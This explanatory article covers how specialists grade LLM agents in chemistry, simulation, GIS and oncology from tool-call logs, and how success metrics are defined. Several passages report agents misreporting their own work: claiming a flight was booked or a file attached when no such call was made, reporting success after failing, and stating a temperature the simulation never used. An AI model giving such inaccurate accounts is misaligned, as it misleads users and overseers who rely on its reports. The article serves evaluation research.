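# Judging LLM agents in specialised fields by reading their tool-call logs and outputs

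## What is in a tool-call log, and what does it mean to grade one by hand?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task by calling software tools in a loop and taking in what they return. Researchers have built such agents for chemistry, medicine, geographic analysis and other specialised fields. To judge how well an agent works, they often have a specialist read the record of each attempt and decide whether it succeeded.

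*MDCrow* (Campbell, Cox and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to evaluate an agent that sets up and analyses molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how the atoms of a molecule move over time. The agent attempted 25 tasks, using models from 2024. For each run (one attempt at one task), experts recorded how many of the required steps the agent completed, whether the result was acceptable, whether a runtime error occurred, and whether the record contained hallucinations (material the model made up).

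### How a tool call works

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model can only write text, and a tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and a value for each argument the model sets. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the updated conversation and writes either another call or an answer. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes a call to `get_weather` with `location` set to Paris, the tool returns 25 °C, and the model writes a sentence containing that figure.

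The developer tells the model which tools exist by supplying a definition of each one. The definition gives the tool's name, a description and a list of parameters, and marks which parameters are required. The model does not receive the tool's code, so if the developer leaves an optional parameter's default value out of the definition, the model has no access to that value before making the call.

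Specialised agents work the same way but with more tools. *Automating MD simulations for Proteins using Large language Models* (Barati Farimani, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2025) describes a model connected to 45 tools for preparing, running and analysing protein simulations. The software checks the arguments of every call against the tool's definition before running it. This check can reject a word where a number belongs, but it can't detect a number that is wrong for the task.

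The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of calling a tool, but it can also end because the model reaches its output length limit or refuses to continue. A run that has stopped may therefore not have done what the user wanted.

### What the log holds

The log is the ordered record of all this. Other writers call it a transcript, a trace or a trajectory. "Trajectory" can be confusing in molecular dynamics, where it means the file of atom positions that a simulation produces. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs.

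The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, any constraints, the standing instructions to the model, and the scaffold, which is Kirgis and colleagues' term for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. These can come from the test's designers, the agent's developers and the company that provides the model, so reconstructing exactly what the agent was given can take some work. The execution is every model message, tool call, result and error message, in order. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric (the written criteria) and decision because grading is also a source of error.

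Not every log contains all of this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, survey 90 studies and compare logging systems by what they record. Some keep the inputs and results of each operation. Others add timings and costs, the model's stated reasoning, the agents' state, or the permissions under which an action ran. A log that kept only the name, time and status of each operation would show that a simulation ran but not the temperature it used. Wang and colleagues also warn that even a detailed log may lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question.

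Logs vary widely in length. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and many of the logs were as long as a novel.

### A short run, line by line

The run below and its tools are fictitious. A user wants a 10-picosecond (ten trillionths of a second) simulation of ubiquitin, a protein of 76 amino acids, at 310 K, roughly body temperature. The user also wants the radius of gyration, which measures how compact the protein is. It is the root-mean-square distance of the protein's atoms from their centre of mass, with each atom weighted by its mass.

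| Line | Entry in the invented log | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input, the request: simulate ubiquitin (structure 1UBQ) for 10 ps at 310 K and give the mean radius of gyration. | This line fixes the protein, the duration, the temperature and the quantity to report. |
| 2 | Input, a tool definition: `run_simulation` requires `structure` and `duration_ps`; `temperature_K` is optional, default 300. | The number 300 appears here and nowhere else in the log. |
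| 3 | Call 1: `fetch_structure(id="1UBQ")`. Result: file saved, 76 residues. | Right protein. The residue count agrees with what a specialist knows of ubiquitin. |
| 4 | Call 2: `clean_structure(file="1UBQ.pdb")`. Result: hydrogens added, crystal water removed. | Routine preparation. The structure file lacks the hydrogen atoms that the simulation needs. |
| 5 | Call 3: `add_water(file="1UBQ_clean.pdb")`. Result: protein placed in a box of water. | The user did not mention water. A specialist would probably expect it, but that is the reader's judgement. |
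| 6 | Call 4: `run_simulation(structure="1UBQ_water.pdb", duration_ps=10)`. Result: completed, 5,000 steps, trajectory saved. | The slip. The call sets no temperature, so the tool ran at 300 K. The call is valid and its result carries no warning. |
| 7 | Call 5: `radius_of_gyration(trajectory="run1.dcd", atoms="protein")`. Result: mean 1.17 nm. | Right tool, and rightly limited to the protein, without the surrounding water. The figure comes from the simulation at 300 K. |
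| 8 | Output, the final answer: the 10 ps simulation at 310 K finished; the mean radius of gyration was 1.17 nm. | The figure matches line 7. Nothing in lines 3 to 7 supports "310 K". |

This log contains no error messages. To catch the mistake, a reader has to notice that an argument is missing from line 6 and connect it with a default in line 2. In a real log, with dozens of tool definitions at the top, those two entries could be many pages apart.

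Some logging systems make the job easier. For each call, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, records both the arguments the model emitted and those the software executed, because the experiment deliberately altered an argument before execution. If the invented log recorded executed values with defaults filled in, line 6 would show 300 K.

The default is also a design decision. In the MDCrow experiments, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept leaving a required pressure out of a simulation call, even when the prompt told them to include it, and they scored poorly. When Campbell and colleagues gave the tool a default of 1 atmosphere, the scores rose sharply. That default helps a user who wants 1 atmosphere, but for a user who wants some other pressure, it would replace a visible failure with a mistake like the one in line 6.

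### What a grader can ask

The agent in the invented run called the right tools, though that judgement depends on how much freedom the grader allows. An agent could have replaced the water with a mathematical approximation, and some specialists would accept that for so short a simulation. Campbell and colleagues penalised missing steps but not extra ones. Microsoft's ready-made graders, documented in *Agent evaluators*, can be set to require that the calls match an expected sequence exactly, include the expected steps in order, or include them in any order.

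Whether the arguments were right is harder to judge, because a call can be well formed and still wrong for the task. Microsoft's grader for arguments applies six criteria. The values must have a basis in the conversation, have the right type and format, and suit the request, and the call must include every required parameter and no unexpected ones. Line 6 easily meets all but one of these. It is doubtful whether its values suit the request, because the call contains no temperature to assess.

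A call can correctly omit an argument if the default is what the user wants. Line 6 would be correct if the user had asked for 300 K. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a program that marked such a call wrong while grading a DNA-analysis task. The tool's definition made the type of mutation optional, with "insertion" as the default. The agent wanted an insertion and omitted the argument, but the program treated the omission as an empty value.

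A grader can then compare the final answer with the tool results to check whether the agent used them faithfully. In line 8, the figure of 1.17 nm is faithful but the temperature is not, because the model copied 310 K from the request. This kind of error is easy to overlook even in a log five entries long. In a sample Microsoft prints to show its log format, a user asks an agent to book a flight to Paris. The agent calls a tool named `search_flights`, gets back a flight number and a time, and tells the user that it has booked the flight, but the sample contains no booking call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar case from actual testing, in which an agent wrote a welcome email telling a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its tool call included no attachment.

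Last, the grader checks whether the answer is correct, which the log alone may not show. The eight lines don't establish that 1.17 nm is a sensible size for ubiquitin, so the grader has to know that already, look it up, or run the simulation again.

### Judging the result and judging the steps

A grader can judge the final result (outcome grading) or the steps that led to it (process grading). For the invented run, outcome grading means judging line 8 and any files the agent left behind, while process grading means checking lines 3 to 7 against lines 1 and 2.

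A folded protein hardly changes shape in 10 picoseconds, so a correct simulation at 310 K would almost certainly give a radius very close to 1.17 nm. An outcome grader using that reference value would pass the run, but a process grader who requires every setting to match the request would fail it.

How much the slip matters depends on what the user wants the number for. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes of simulation agents into benign, loud and silent ones. A benign error departs from the instructions without spoiling the physics. A loud error crashes the simulation or gives absurd results, as when an agent sets 3000 K where the user asked for 300 K. With a silent error, the simulation finishes normally but produces plausible, invalid data. The paper describes severity as a continuum,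 and its clearest example is the time step, the interval between successive calculations of the atoms' positions. If the user asks for 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 is benign and only makes the simulation slower, a step of 3 silently corrupts the results, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation immediately.

The error in line 6 is somewhere between benign and silent. The missing 10 degrees don't matter to a user who wants a rough size for ubiquitin. But another user might want to compare the protein at 300 K and at 310 K, and both runs would actually be at 300 K. According to Park and colleagues, a silent error can be caught only by inspecting the simulation script, and the equivalent of that script in the invented run is the call in line 6.

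Outcome grading can go beyond the agent's closing message, though. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, simulation software can write the temperature to a file as it runs, and an outcome grader who opened that file would find 300 K without reading any tool calls.

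### Who gives the verdict

A person, a fixed program or another language model can grade an agent on its result, its steps or both.

An automatic check is a fixed program that passes or fails a run. One such program might compare the reported radius with a reference value and pass the invented run, while another might require a temperature of 310 K in the simulation call and fail it. Gurram's validator, which the experiment applied to simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, passes a run only if the agent called the required tools with the right executed arguments, left the right state behind, and gave an answer whose values are supported by the correct tool results or the user's request. On the invented run, a program of this design would reject the executed temperature but accept "310 K" in the final answer, because that value appears in the user's request.

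A model judge is a language model that reads the log or the output and grades the run, usually against a written rubric. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) checks separately whether the agent performed the main action, got every specific detail right, used its tools validly, avoided unintended side effects and gave accurate information. A run passes only if it meets all five criteria. The judge uses tool results and the state of the database as evidence and disregards the agent's own account of what it did. The invented run would meet the first criterion and should fail the second, provided the judge detects the missing argument. Model judges vary in how reliably they detect such errors.

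In hand grading, a person reads the log and the output and judges the agent's work. The grader can use knowledge that isn't in the log, for instance that a simulated protein normally needs water around it, or that someone who asks for 310 K probably has the human body in mind. The grader can also judge how serious a mistake is, not only spot it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend reading some logs by hand even when programs will do most of the searching, because researchers need to know what the runs look like before they can tell a program what to search for.

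A specialist's verdict may be a single word, which is a good reason to store the criteria and the decision with the log, following Kirgis and colleagues. If the only judgement recorded for the invented run is "pass", later readers can't tell whether the grader saw the 300 K and excused it or missed it.

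## Why do specialists grade runs by hand, and how do they do it?

Researchers in specialised fields grade runs by hand mainly because their tasks often have more than one acceptable answer, though hand grading is slow and a second specialist may not agree with the first. In quantum chemistry, which calculates how electrons behave in molecules, every practical method is an approximation. Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *El Agente Quntur* that no single method is best for every problem and that different choices can give substantially different results. Two competent chemists may therefore report different numbers for the same molecule, and a program that compares each answer with one stored value would mark at least one of them wrong.

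Some tasks have no stored answer to compare with an agent's output, because nobody may have done the calculation before or the product may be a written interpretation. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents for geographic analysis by comparing their output files with reference files, but acknowledges that this method can't score open-ended tasks or purely cartographic ones, where the map is the product.

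Specialists also grade by hand because it can take less time than writing automatic checks. If a specialist needs *h* hours to grade one run and *c* hours to write and verify a check for one task, the check saves time only when there are more than *c*/*h* runs of that task. For example, if grading takes 20 minutes and the check takes eight hours (both figures are invented), the check saves time only after 24 runs. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues had ten runs per task, so at those rates, writing the checks would have taken longer than grading the whole study by hand. A check is more likely to save time in a benchmark that other people will use for years, because they can apply it to every new model.

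### El Agente Quntur: a rubric with points

El Agente Quntur is a system of 58 specialised agents that plan and run calculations in ORCA, a quantum chemistry program. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues gave it 17 tasks and ran each one five times. The tasks included the acidity of acetic acid in water, the fluorescence rate of formaldehyde and the effect of a nitro group on the charge distribution of benzene. Every prompt named the approximation to use and asked for a written report.

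For comparison, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, again five times each. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5, the most advanced Claude model at the time. Claude Code could search the web and had basic support for preparing and running ORCA files, but the researchers wrote no further chemistry instructions for it.

They also considered a fixed, fully automatic grading scheme but rejected it, reasoning that no such scheme could encode the flexibility in each question "without penalizing legitimate alternatives". They chose instead to judge the agents as chemists judge one another's work, using a four-part rubric.

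| Part of the rubric | Default share | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15% | The plan answers the question, independent calculations run in parallel, and the agent justifies any change of method. |
| Geometry generation | 20% | The agent builds every molecule the task needs, correctly. |
| Input files and execution | 35% | The calculation type, method, charge and other settings suit the task, and the files run. |
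| Post-processing and reporting | 30% | The agent extracts the right numbers, converts them correctly into chemical results and writes a good report. |

The shares vary with the task. Planning counts for 30% in the acetic acid task, while input files count for 50% in a task that depends on unusual ORCA settings. The graders inspected the molecular structures, input files, outputs, scripts and plots as well as the final report. They published four marks for each Quntur run, with a short reason for any deduction.

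An agent can correct its own mistakes without losing marks under the rubric. One task was to calculate how the energy of butadiene changes as the molecule twists about its central bond. In four of the five runs, Quntur first set up the rotation in the wrong direction, noticed the problem and corrected it. The graders deducted nothing, and all five runs scored 100.

Quntur averaged 90.5 out of 100 over all 17 tasks, and Claude Code averaged 61.7. Quntur scored higher on every task and used about a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Claude Code's last two runs used a higher reasoning setting, which did not improve the results.

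A run can score highly and still give a wrong answer, so a mean of 90.5 doesn't imply that about nine answers in ten were right. The acetic acid task asked for the pKa, a measure of acidity on which each unit is a factor of ten. The experimental value is about 4.8. Quntur's five runs gave main results between 8.48 and 13.02, so even the best was wrong by a factor of several thousand, yet they scored between 81 and 90. The graders gave full marks for the molecular structures in all five runs and for the input files in four, and they took off between 5 and 12 of the 30 marks for post-processing and reporting. The scores may fairly measure how well the agent set up a difficult calculation, but none of the five answers would be useful to a chemist who needed the pKa.

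Ten of the paper's authors evaluated the runs, including the two who conceived the project and developed the software. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues don't say whether the graders knew which system had produced a run, or whether two people ever graded the same one. The rubrics seem to have been written with Quntur in mind. The rubric for a task on the shapes of the amino acid serine mentions Quntur, and the planning criteria reward parallel execution, one of Quntur's design features. The acknowledgements thank the paper's reviewers for suggestions about the Claude Code comparison, so the rubrics may be older than the comparison.

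Even so, the 29-point gap has a real basis, because many of Claude Code's deductions are for faults anyone can verify in the published files, such as a required calculation missing from all five runs. But how many marks to deduct for a missing calculation is a judgement, and people with an interest in the result made it.

One of the printed rubrics also contains a mistake. The task is about which carbon atoms in toluene are most reactive, but the reporting criteria include the energies of a transition state (the highest-energy arrangement along a reaction path), which the task doesn't involve. Four of the five Quntur runs still received full marks for reporting, so the graders evidently ignored the irrelevant criteria and marked what the task required. A program would have needed someone to correct the rubric first. But a reader who wants to repeat the grading has no written record of the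 criteria the graders used.

### MDCrow: counting the steps

Campbell and colleagues used a simpler method in February 2025 for MDCrow, the molecular dynamics agent described earlier. They wrote 25 prompts and listed the minimum subtasks each one required. The shortest prompts had one subtask, such as downloading a protein's structure, and the longest had ten. One of the longest asked for simulations of a protein at 100, 200 and 300 K, with analyses of its size and folded structure at each temperature, which required one download, three simulations and six analyses.

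Seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic attempted each prompt once, for a total of 175 runs. The newest model was from August 2024. The experts counted completed subtasks and otherwise gave only yes-or-no marks for accuracy, runtime errors and hallucinations. They did not grade the quality of the plan or the report.

MDCrow was accurate on 18 of 25 prompts (72%) with GPT-4o and 17 (68%) with Llama 3 405B. GPT-4o with only a Python interpreter and the necessary software packages was accurate on 28%. The experts recorded hallucinations in 32% of the runs with GPT-3.5 and in none of those with GPT-4o or Llama 3 405B. The paper doesn't report who the experts were, how many took part or whether they knew which model they were grading.

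Campbell and colleagues also define accuracy in two ways. In the main text, they define it as consistency with the expected trajectory, or course of the run, and say they did not compare results with a fixed reference. In a figure caption, they define it as whether the agent gave an acceptable final answer. An agent that reached an acceptable answer by an unexpected route would be accurate under the caption's definition but might not be under the main text's. An expert could record a "yes" using either definition, so the 72% might measure only the agents' answers or partly their methods too.

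The subtask lists have errors too. One prompt asks for simulations at pH 5.0 and 8.8, but its list specifies pH 5.5 and 8.0. Another prompt asks for the protein's final folded structure, but its subtasks list the surface area exposed to the solvent instead. A program that graded runs against these lists would penalise an agent for doing what the user asked. An expert who read the prompt could avoid that, although the paper doesn't report how the experts handled either case.

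### When an early mistake costs later marks

MDCrow's graders took off one mark for a failed step and one for each later step that the agent couldn't perform as a result. In the ten-step example, an agent that can't download the protein structure scores 0 out of 10, because every other step depends on it. If only the 200 K simulation fails, the agent loses the marks for that simulation and its two analyses and scores 7. If only one of the analyses fails, it scores 9.

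This score is a reasonable measure of how much work the user receives, but it is less useful for measuring how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that fails at the download has made one mistake and scores 0, while an agent that gets three separate analyses wrong scores 7. The first agent might have done every later step perfectly if the download had worked, but the score doesn't measure that.

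The printed Quntur rubrics contain no general rule for such cases, and the graders treated them differently. In one run, Quntur had to compare two molecules and built one with the right atoms joined in the wrong arrangement. The graders took off about half the marks in all four parts of the rubric, and the run scored 48. In another task, Quntur had to surround acetic acid with water molecules, and in every run it tended to miss the most stable arrangement. According to the graders' notes, this made the calculated energies less accurate, but they deducted marks only for geometry and scored the runs between 85 and 90.

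The graders may have had good reason to treat the two errors differently, since a calculation on the wrong molecule doesn't answer the question asked, while a poor arrangement of the right molecules only makes the answer less accurate. But without a written rule, another grader could reasonably have deducted marks for the inaccurate energies too.

A researcher can also correct the early mistake and let the agent continue. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues did this in two harder case studies outside the 17 tasks. Quntur couldn't build suitable starting structures for two reactions involving metals, so the researchers supplied them and the agent completed the work. This lets graders judge the later steps separately, which a cascading penalty prevents, but the run no longer shows what the agent can do alone.

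### Fields that wrote checks

Some developers of specialised agents have prepared reference answers in advance. *ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) evaluated an agent for computational chemistry on 260 problems, using models from 2024. The problems came from 13 templates, such as calculating the energy released or absorbed by a given reaction at a given temperature. The molecules or reactions varied within a template, but the prompt specified the same calculation method, conditions and output file names each time, so each problem could have a single reference answer.

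Each reference answer was a structured file containing the tool calls that an expert would make and the results those calls should produce. A second language model put the agent's answer into a fixed structure too, using the record of the run. Pham and colleagues then checked whether the final answer was correct and counted the agent's tool calls. They don't say how they compared answers with the references, for instance how close a calculated energy had to be.

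The fixed structure also caused errors. Some agents ran the right calculation but then left values out of the final answer or confused two number formats. Researchers who want to feed the output into other software would count those as real failures, but a chemist reading the log might give credit for the calculation. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to look up a molecule because it assumed the tool wouldn't accept the long systematic name. When a person told it to try anyway, it found the right answer. Pham and colleagues marked such responses wrong because their rules allowed no human help.

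Pothuri and colleagues built a much larger set of checks for geographic information systems, which are software for storing and analysing map data. They began with about 110,000 discussions on a forum for professional users and reduced them to 349 tasks, set in six regions with public data. A typical task is to find how much of the area around each New York census tract is parkland. Each task specifies the output file, its columns and its coordinate system.

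Claude Fable 5, which was not among the models under test, wrote a reference solution for each task and ran it to produce the expected output file. A program checked that the tool names and arguments were valid. Three co-authors who specialise in the field then traced every solution by hand, inspecting the intermediate files and the resulting maps. They found mistakes that the program could not detect. For example, some solutions calculated slopes from elevation data whose horizontal positions were still in degrees of latitude and longitude. This calculation runs without an error and produces a plausible map. The specialists also removed tasks with ambiguous wording.

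After that, a program graded the outputs without a human reader. It compared each one with the reference file and required numbers to agree to within about 0.01%. In July 2026, six models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,094 runs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 32.7% of the tasks. It scored 0.663 on a separate scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial agreement with the reference. As with Quntur's pKa results, giving partial credit makes performance look much better than accepting only correct answers.

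The specialists were still needed, but they did their work before the runs. They read 349 reference solutions instead of 2,094 runs, and they won't have to read anything more when the next model appears.

### Is hand grading unavoidable?

Campbell and colleagues wrote that the assessment of MDCrow "had to be done by hand", but this seems doubtful for seven of the 25 prompts. Those seven involve no simulation or literature search. They ask the agent to download or clean a file, save an image, or report facts such as how many chains and atoms a protein has. A program could check most of that against the file itself or a public database.

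The simulation prompts are harder to check automatically. A simulation normally starts from random velocities, so two correct runs give slightly different curves, and a check would have to accept a range of values. A program could still verify the temperature, the duration and that each requested plot exists. But for another prompt, the agent has to identify the parameters people commonly use to simulate fibronectin, a protein that helps cells attach to their surroundings. The literature contains several defensible answers, and judging them takes someone who knows the field.

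Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues make a stronger argument, because they explain that a grading program would fail by rejecting valid alternatives. The geographic tasks show that this depends on whether the alternatives lead to different valid answers. In 156 of the 349 tasks, at least one model passed without an operation that the reference solution had used. The grading program accepted these runs because it compared only the output files, and the different methods had produced the same output.

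That sometimes happened in the geographic tasks as well. One task asked for a point inside each neighbourhood of the San Francisco Bay Area, without saying which point. The agent chose its points before converting the map to another coordinate system, while the reference solution converted the map first. Both sets of points were inside the right neighbourhoods, but they differed, so the program failed the run and gave it a closeness score of zero. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of unfair penalty. Here, though, a better program would be enough. It could test whether each point is inside its neighbourhood, as the user asked, rather than whether it matches the reference.

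Different valid methods in quantum chemistry often give different numbers, but every Quntur prompt named a method, which removed much of that variation. For one task, the reaction of chloride with methyl chloride, the graders compared the reported energies with values they had calculated themselves and awarded up to 10% of the marks for agreement. A program could have made that comparison, but it would have been less able to judge the choices that the prompts left open, such as how to represent the water around acetic acid, or the quality of the report's explanation.

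So hand grading is avoidable for many specialised tasks, provided that someone fixes the method and the form of the output in advance, but this narrows the set of tasks. Pham and colleagues used their prompts to settle many decisions that a chemist would normally make. Pothuri and colleagues discarded ambiguous requests, although working out what a client means is part of an analyst's job. A high score on such tasks is good evidence that an agent can carry out a well-specified analysis, but weaker evidence that it can choose the right one.

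### One run under three rubrics

The grade for the invented run from the previous section depends heavily on the rubric. The agent simulated ubiquitin at 300 K but reported the protein's radius of 1.17 nm as a result for the requested 310 K.

As before, the run passes if only the answer counts and fails if every setting must match the request. Suppose that, under the first rubric, the grader accepts any answer within 0.05 nm of 1.18 nm, the value a correct simulation gives.

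A grader could give partial credit using the default shares from the Quntur rubric. The agent would get 15 out of 15 for a sound plan and 20 out of 20 for the right protein. The grader could split the 35 marks for input and execution equally among the structure, the water, the duration, the temperature and successful completion, and deduct 7 for the temperature. The 30 marks for analysis and reporting could be split equally among using the right file, calculating the radius correctly and describing the work accurately, with 10 deducted for stating the wrong temperature. The total would be 83.

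A stricter grader might object that the radius belongs to a simulation the user didn't ask for, and give no marks for analysis and reporting. The total then falls to 63, because the earlier mistake also loses marks in these later steps.

| Rubric | Deciding fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.17 nm is within 0.05 nm of 1.18 nm | Pass |
| All-or-nothing process | The simulation call sets no temperature | Fail |
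| Partial credit, no cascade | 7 marks lost for the setting and 10 for the false statement | 83 out of 100 |
| Partial credit, with cascade | The analysis used the wrong simulation | 63 out of 100 |

If the researchers count 70 as a pass, the two partial-credit graders reach opposite verdicts on the same log. Counting subtasks, as Campbell and colleagues did, can also produce different scores. The request has three subtasks, which are to download the structure, run the simulation and calculate the radius. The agent scores 3 out of 3 if a simulation at the wrong temperature still counts as completed, and 2 out of 3 if it doesn't. An expert who also rejects the radius, because it came from the wrong simulation, would give 1 out of 3.

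A score of 83 also doesn't show what the mistake was. A run at the correct temperature could lose the same 17 marks for a badly written report and still give the radius the user asked for. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues printed reasons beside their scores, so a reader can tell such cases apart.

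## What do "accuracy" and "success rate" count?

Researchers usually combine their verdicts on individual runs into a percentage and call it "accuracy" or "success rate", but neither term has a fixed meaning. The percentage depends on what they count and what they divide by, which could be the number of tool calls, statements, runs or patients.

### Ten runs and 40 calls

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks like the invented ubiquitin task, once each. In each task, the user names a small protein and asks for a short simulation at 310 K and the protein's radius of gyration. The agent normally needs four calls per task, one each to download the structure, prepare it, run the simulation and measure the radius. It makes 40 calls in all.

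| Run | Calls | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 20 | Every step was right. | Right |
| 6 | 4 | The simulation ran at 300 K, but the radius was still close enough to the correct value. | Right |
| 7 | 4 | The agent called a tool that measures the distance between the two ends of the protein chain. | Wrong |
| 8 | 4 | The agent downloaded the wrong protein. | Wrong |
| 9 | 3 | The simulation call returned an error and the agent's software crashed. | None |
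| 10 | 5 | The agent ran the simulation twice, requested the radius from a file that didn't exist, got an error and reached its output limit. | None |

These ten runs yield at least seven different percentages.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-selection accuracy | Calls to the right tool for the step | All calls | 39/40 = 97.5% |
| Tool-call success rate | Calls that executed without an error | All calls | 38/40 = 95% |
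| Completion rate | Runs that delivered an answer | All runs | 8/10 = 80% |
| Answer accuracy among completed runs | Right answers | Runs that delivered an answer | 6/8 = 75% |
| Subtask completion | Subtasks done correctly | All required subtasks | 21/30 = 70% |
| Task success rate, judged on the answer | Right answers | All runs | 6/10 = 60% |
| Task success rate, judged on answer and log | Right answers with a sound log | All runs | 5/10 = 50% |

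Subtask completion counts three subtasks per task (structure, simulation and radius). As in the MDCrow grading, a mistake in one subtask also fails the later subtasks that depend on it, so run 6 gets credit for one subtask and run 8 for none. If the grader judged each subtask separately, the total would be 24 out of 30, or 80%.

A developer could publish any of these figures as "success" or "accuracy", and the arithmetic would be correct. The agent selects tools with 97.5% accuracy, uses them with a 95% success rate, successfully completes 80% of its runs, and answers with 75% accuracy. But someone who wants to know how often a new request would return the right number needs the 60% figure, and someone who also needs the simulation to have run as requested needs the 50% figure.

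The task success rate is the completion rate times the answer accuracy among completed runs, here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If a paper reports only the 75%, the reader can't work out the completion rate.

### Published definitions

Researchers define the call-level measures in slightly different ways. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, defines tool-selection accuracy as the share of steps at which the agent chose the tool labelled as correct. This works poorly when a task has several acceptable routes, because someone has to decide in advance which tool is correct at each step. The survey measures the correctness of arguments separately. Run 8 would lose credit on that measure, because the agent called the right download tool with the wrong protein's name.

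For the tool-call success rate, *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) counts a call as successful if the tool exists and the execution succeeds, so a call to a tool the model made up is a failure. The wrong measurement in run 7 and the wrong protein in run 8 both count as successes.

Other papers use similar names for shares of tasks. In *EgoBench* (2026), which tests agents on video filmed from the user's point of view, "tool success" is the share of tasks in which the agent made every necessary call, with extra calls allowed. A single missing call fails the task, so this figure can be far lower than the share of individual calls the agent got right, which *EgoBench* also reports. Its main figure is a joint success rate based on both the calls and the final state of the database.

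The completion rate is the easiest to mistake for success, because "completed the task" can mean either that the agent stopped or that it did what the user wanted. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting an "answer-completion rate", the share of tasks for which the agent produces a final answer, and measuring the quality of the answers separately. An agent can also finish by giving up, and *ToolTurns* (2026) counted how often nine agents did so. The agent that gave up most often did so in 12.4% of the calls that ended a subtask, and its task success rate was 55.2%. The one that gave up least often did so in 0.1% of those calls, but its success rate was only 69.6%, so in nearly all of its failures it finished as if it had done the job.

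A success rate is also unreliable if it counts the runs that the agent itself reports as successful. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot, and counted a run as successful only if the simulated world met the task's requirements after the agent ended the run. The researchers compared these results with the models' own reports and found that models sometimes reported success after failing.

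A low error rate doesn't imply a high success rate, even over the same tasks. *Rule2DRC* (2026) evaluates agents that write scripts for checking chip layouts against manufacturing rules. Its error rate is the share of tasks in which the script fails to compile or run. Its success rate is the share in which the script finds exactly the same violations as a reference script on every test layout. A script that runs but finds the wrong violations counts toward neither rate, so the two can total much less than 100%.

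"Accuracy" on its own usually refers to answers, but the standard for a right answer varies, as with MDCrow's two definitions. In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), an evaluation of agents for geographic analysis, people checked the output files for the right fields, number of features, values and coordinate system. For complex tasks, they accepted any output that achieved the purpose of the analysis. This standard is sensible, but a stricter inspector could get a different accuracy from the same files.

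### Five denominators in one oncology study

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) used several of these measures to evaluate an agent, built on GPT-4, that helped to plan cancer treatment. The agent could measure tumours on scans, predict mutations from images of tissue, search the web and a database of cancer mutations, and do arithmetic. It then retrieved passages from medical guidelines and wrote an answer with citations.

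The researchers wrote 20 fictional patient cases, mostly involving cancers of the digestive system, with three or four questions or instructions each. The agent attempted each case once. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology graded the results independently, and the majority verdict counted. If the vote was tied, the worst verdict counted, which could only lower the agent's scores. For example, a statement that two clinicians considered correct and two considered harmful counted as harmful.

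The paper's introduction describes the evaluation as blinded. According to the methods section, the investigators had not seen the agent's responses when they decided which tools and statements to expect, but they were not blinded when they assessed the outcomes.

| What the clinicians counted | Fraction | Percentage | Names in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tool uses that the agent carried out | 56/64 | 87.5% | Success rate, accuracy |
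| Paragraphs of the responses that were correct | 223/245 | 91.0% | Correctness, correct clinical conclusions |
| Expected statements that appeared in the responses | 95/109 | 87.2% | Completeness, success rate, decision-making accuracy |
| Subquestions that the agent answered | 63/67 | 94.0% | Helpfulness |
| Citations that supported the agent's statement | 194/257 | 75.5% | Citation correctness |

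According to the abstract, the agent "reached correct clinical conclusions in 91.0% of cases". The study had 20 patient cases, but the 91.0% is a share of 245 paragraphs, which the researchers obtained by dividing each response wherever a citation appeared or the topic changed. Most readers would take it as the share of patients the agent was right about, which could not be 91%, since 18 out of 20 is 90% and 19 out of 20 is 95%.

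The clinicians judged 16 of the other 22 paragraphs incorrect and six potentially harmful. If those 22 were spread across all the patients, every one of the 20 responses would contain a mistake. If they were concentrated in a few long responses, most patients would have received entirely correct advice. Ferber and colleagues supply the detailed evaluations in supplementary tables, but none of the five headline figures is a share of patients. (Nor do 245 paragraphs about 20 patients carry as much evidence as 245 separate patients would.)

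TU Dresden's press release (2025) repeated the abstract's wording that the agent was correct "in 91% of cases" and added that it cited guidelines accurately "in over 75% of its responses". The 75% figure is actually a share of citations. A response could contain a dozen citations, some good and some irrelevant, so the share of responses in which every citation was accurate may be much lower.

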